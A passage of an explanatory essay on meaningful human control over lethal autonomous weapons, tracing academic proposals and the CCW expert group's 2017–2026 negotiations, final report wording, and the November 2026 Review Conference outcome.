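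Most attempts to apply the conditions have involved cars. *Meaningful human control* (2021) treats tracking and tracing as high-level requirements that still need to be translated into properties of actual systems. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) uses a scheme that sorts the reasons a car should track into moral (e.g. obeying regulations), strategic (e.g. going home), tactical (e.g. overtaking) and operational (e.g. steering). If the driver wants a smooth lane change, the car should change lanes in a way the driver finds smooth. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of how people drive with questionnaires about how much control they feel they have.

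These methods make the conditions more usable, but they transfer poorly to weapons. Drivers can report whether a car did what they wanted, and other road users mostly try to avoid a crash. An enemy tries to deceive the weapon, and the people the weapon attacks by mistake may not be able to report anything.

### Weapons that campaigners would ban

Under this account, a highly autonomous weapon could kill people without a supervisor and still be under meaningful human control. But such control is necessary for acceptable use, not sufficient, so other rules can still prohibit the weapon. This answers the charge of endorsing unlawful attacks, but not the objection that a machine should never decide who dies. Someone who holds that view will not be reassured by knowing that the machine tracked the right reasons and that a general can answer for it. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would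 need a justification from outside the account, such as human dignity or the practical difficulty of sparing the wounded.

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini include dignity in a rival proposal, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They start from three jobs that humans must always do: act as a fail-safe when the weapon goes wrong, remain in a position where a court could hold them responsible, and ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives. States in the GGE had already agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force, but had not agreed on what control this requires.

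The two authors then make the required level of control depend on the weapon and how it is used. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, presents an earlier version of the proposal with the same five levels, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the human does | Status under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Allowed by default |
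| L2 | Chooses among targets that a program suggests | Allowed by default |
| L3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | Only by agreed exception, for example against targets planned in advance |
| L4 | Watches and can abort the attack | Only by agreed exception, for example for defences against missiles and shells |
| L5 | Sets the mission and takes no further part | Incompatible with meaningful human control |

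Exceptions are "if-then" rules about a weapon's purpose, where it will operate and how it works. If a weapon only defends against objects and operates in sufficiently structured surroundings, then a human on the loop is enough. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making are reasons for stricter control.

The default is stricter than keeping a human in the loop, because it excludes ordinary approval of the machine's choice. If CNAS is right about its mode, the battery that shot down the Tornado was at L3, so the default would have ruled out that mode. It is doubtful that L2 would have saved the aircraft, because when a screen shows one target and the crew has a minute, choosing from the program's suggestions is much the same as approving its selection. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly address this problem by also requiring better training, and weapons that can explain their choices in terms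 a person can understand.

The British Brimstone missile shows how the two approaches differ. In one mode it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has marked out. A pilot who knows that the box contains only enemy tanks, understands the missile's sensor and accepts responsibility for the result could arguably satisfy both tracking and tracing. Amoroso and Tamburrini call the missile a borderline case but would not exempt it, because the weapon, not the pilot, picks the individual target. Their rule is easier to enforce, since it is easier for an inspector to establish who picked the target than whether a system would have responded to reasons that never arose. But it is also cruder, and could forbid an attack that the pilot understood very well.

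Their rule depends heavily on agreement between states, because any use that states have not jointly exempted stays under the default. If exemptions required consensus, as CCW decisions do, one objecting state could block them, and the militaries that want autonomous weapons would need the others' permission. But those militaries would first have to accept the default, and any one of them could block it under the same consensus rule.

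## What the expert group agreed, 2017 to 2026

The consensus rule also limited what the GGE could agree about control. In its first years the group agreed on wording that governments with opposite aims could all accept, and this wording dealt more with responsibility than with control. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) set out ten possible guiding principles. The group added an eleventh in 2019, and the parties to the CCW endorsed the list.

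Under one principle, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because they cannot pass accountability to a machine. The principle added in 2019 concerns "human-machine interaction", which should ensure that a weapon's use complies with the law but may take various forms at various stages of the weapon's life. None of the eleven principles mentions meaningful human control. A government could satisfy the principle on responsibility by naming a commander who answers for everything a weapon does, even actions the commander could not have foreseen or stopped.

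The group also considered, but did not agree to, the more demanding idea that states would ensure that a human operator or commander "exercises judgement over the operational context", partly through constraints. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* lists this among the possible points of consensus.

In May 2023 the expert group agreed on some limits to how armies use lethal autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, states must ensure that they comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle. To do so, they should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and how long and over what area it operates. These limits resemble the ICRC's proposals, but each state decides for itself when they are necessary.

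### A compromise phrase

In 2023 the parties also gave the group the more ambitious task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration, so governments could work on its content without first deciding whether it would bind them. In 2024 the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put forward a draft, which he kept revising and which became known as the rolling text.

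The rolling text's central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combined both sides' language. "Judgement" is the American term and "control" is the campaigners', while "context-appropriate" preserves the American view that the right level varies from weapon to weapon. The phrase did not settle what a state would have to do. The chair wrote a background paper on it, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegates were still debating the phrase's meaning in September 2025. At that session, 42 states called for negotiations on the basis of the rolling text.

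The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, made such judgement and control necessary to keep the use and effects of LAWS within international law. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, notes that the chair had moved the phrase from the second part of the text to the third. The second part restates general law, while the third contains the prohibitions and requirements. The phrase now comes directly before the measures by which states "should" put it into practice.

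The United States refused "human control" at the March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. This would have shifted the standard from what people can do about the weapon to the attitude in which they use it. A commander can decide carefully and in good faith to launch a weapon that nobody can influence afterwards.

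### The last week

The group's final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two drafts of the final report, circulated on 7 July and 3 September, and the adopted version, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The group had not finished by the evening of Friday 4 September, so the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting overrun without changing its official date. The report therefore counts as adopted on 4 September, although Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) places the end of the talks in the early hours of the 5th, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday.

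The text became shorter during the week. Under the December version, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. On 3 September the chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, he explains that some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland called what remained the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against diluting it further.

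After further cuts, Human Rights Watch reports, the adopted version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only IHL, whereas earlier drafts covered international law in general. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Armenia was still welcoming the safeguards on reliability on the Thursday afternoon, so at least one of these cuts came very late.

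The loss of predictability and reliability matters to anyone who wanted meaningful human control. Richard Moyes of Article 36 had made predictable, reliable and transparent technology the first of his four elements, since people cannot judge an attack in advance if they do not know what the weapon will do. Part of the idea survived. When the chair presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week, he described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of LAWS "can be understood". But the December draft had asked states to ensure actual understanding of a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects, through testing, guidance and training. The chair explained on 3 September that he had changed the wording because understanding itself is difficult to ensure. A state might now comply even if a commander never reads the manual, provided that the manual is clear. The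 philosophers' tracing condition has the same loophole on its lenient reading.

### What became of the measures on human control

The December draft listed measures for achieving human judgement and control, four of which bear directly on supervision. The third column below gives the evidence on what happened to each of the four, from statements made just before and after the report's adoption.

| Measure | Draft of December 2025 | Evidence on the adopted report |
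|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | A responsible chain of command and control, with a human assessing legal obligations and due regard for ethics | The reference to ethics is gone, according to Human Rights Watch, which does not report the loss of the chain of command |
| Operational limits | Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Not among the losses that Human Rights Watch lists |
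| Mission parameters | No significant change by the system without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission | Still in the text as paragraph 36(d) hours before adoption, according to Türkiye |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Not among the losses that Human Rights Watch lists; exact wording uncertain |

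The measure on deactivation comes closest to a human on the loop, but the December draft did not require one. Because of the "and/or", a state could choose between a weapon that somebody can switch off in time and one that switches itself off. A drone that destroys itself after 30 minutes without finding a target would have satisfied the measure, even if jamming cut its radio link a minute after launch and nobody could recall it. Such a timer limits how long the danger lasts, but it would not protect a bus that drove into the search area in the tenth minute.

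Some form of this measure probably survived. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, urged states to keep the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon, so the measure was in the draft at the start of the final week. It does not appear in the list of losses, which suggests but does not prove that it was still there at the end. Whether states can still choose a self-destruct mechanism instead of a human veto depends on the exact wording, which neither Human Rights Watch nor the chair quoted. Nothing in their accounts suggests that the group made the veto compulsory in the final week, when most other changes weakened the text.

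The measure on mission parameters stops a weapon from changing its own task, but a commander could still authorise a very broad task, such as hunting tanks across a province for a month.

Human Rights Watch also asked on 1 September that the word "human" be linked to both "judgment" and "control", which suggests that a proposed revision had separated them. The request appears to have failed. Hours before the adoption, the Turkish delegate referred to "control and human judgment", and the chair used the same order when he presented the adopted report. In that order, "human" applies only to "judgment". Neither speaker used "context-appropriate". The wording is uncertain because both remarks come from machine-made transcripts and Human Rights Watch's own summary uses "human control and judgment", but two speakers are unlikely to have chosen such an unnatural order by accident.

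The position of the adjective "human" matters because states disagree on what control means. The wording could let a government argue that a geographical limit in the software is "control" even if no person can intervene. Others could reply that the law binds people, not machines, so any control must ultimately be human. However, the United States had rejected the phrase "human control" in March, and this word order avoids it.

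### Whether paragraph 25 covers a ship's gun

Paragraph 25 of the report describes the weapons to which all this applies, lethal autonomous weapon systems, as combinations of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The Phalanx is a useful test of this description because a sailor can press its abort button at any time.

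The gun, radar and computer clearly operate together, and in automatic mode they find and attack targets by themselves. The first of two remaining doubts is whether the gun kills anyone, since its usual target is a missile with nobody aboard. Before the paragraph was adopted, the chair gave his understanding of it, recorded in the UN's machine transcript of the session. He said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement, and that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. The Phalanx can shoot down a crewed aircraft, so it is capable of lethal engagement whatever its designers built it for.

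The second doubt is whether a gun with an abort button can attack "without intervention". The phrase could mean that nobody is able to intervene, which would put a supervised gun outside the paragraph, or that the weapon does not need anyone to intervene. The emphasis on capability favours the second reading, because a gun that fires when the sailor does nothing is capable of attacking without intervention, and a sailor who only watches has not intervened. The Pentagon's definition, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, removes the doubt by expressly including supervised weapons that an operator can override. The sentence that Sari quotes from paragraph 25 has no such clause.

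The paragraph also makes an exception for a "specific group of targets", a phrase also used in the American directive. The chair explained that this means a group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined. A category within which the system chooses the objects does not qualify. The Phalanx works from criteria that programmers wrote years earlier, so the exception does not cover it. The drones sent after a formation of tanks that then scatters are as hard to classify here as under the Pentagon's rules.

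On the chair's understanding, the Phalanx is a lethal autonomous weapon system, although it has an abort button. It would apparently remain one even when the crew switches it to a mode that requires approval for each shot, because it still has the autonomous capability. The same goes for the Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode. Paragraph 25 prohibits nothing, however, so this classification alone does not restrict navies. A gun that defends a ship over open water would meet most of the measures on control without any change, and a later agreement might exempt such guns, since paragraph 25(c) leaves room for future understandings.

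Sari is more concerned about how far the paragraph extends beyond the weapon. Earlier drafts covered "functionally integrated" components, roughly those the weapon needs in order to work. This excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted text covers components "operating together". The chair thought this meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a network where any of several sensors may find the target and any of several weapons may attack it, it may be impossible to tell in advance which combination counts as the weapon system. Assets that only might contribute to an attack might then need the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires for new weapons.

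Human control is also more complicated if the weapon system is a changing network, because it is harder to identify the "human being operating" it. The sailor with the abort button supervises one gun and may know nothing about the radar on another ship that supplied the target.

### Türkiye's reading and Austria's regret

Türkiye joined the consensus but asked the chair to record its conditions. In its reading, references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. It read the rule on mission parameters as allowing a weapon to act by itself within parameters that a human has authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself. It also took the word "must" in the report to reflect only obligations that each state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol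 I and did not want the report to bring in that treaty's rules indirectly. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

Türkiye's statement does not bind other states, but its reading on constant control seems sound. The December draft did not require such control either, and neither Article 36 nor the ICRC asks for a person to steer the weapon throughout. The claim that the text adds nothing to existing law matters more, because it would mean that the phrase on control only restates existing duties. Many governments had spent three years on the phrase hoping it would create a new duty.

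Austria was among them. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said the result was well below Austria's expectations and complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The delegate still called the agreed elements a solid basis, but argued that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve what the group had failed to resolve in its last week. Austria wanted the Review Conference to open negotiations on a protocol.

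### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had grown. In September Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, 70 of them parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. By the middle of the conference, the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had reached 98, though a state can support an instrument without supporting immediate negotiations under the CCW.

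Votes at the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, showed wider but shallower agreement. A resolution on autonomous weapons received 156 votes in favour in 2025, and another received 163 on 29 October 2026. The 2025 text, resolution 80/57, committed the governments that voted for it to very little. It reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with IHL, but it did not call for urgent negotiations on a treaty, which disappointed Stop Killer Robots.

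The parties considered two timetables for a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Russia had already told the preparatory meeting that the GGE should remain "a forum for discussions".

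The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. It kept Schialer's end date but not his draft protocol. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the experts will keep developing their text until 2028 and are to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, likewise reports that the parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

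The conference was able to end in agreement because it left the question of legal force to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), but every state kept its veto. A state that opposes a treaty can block the recommendation in the GGE and later block the protocol itself.
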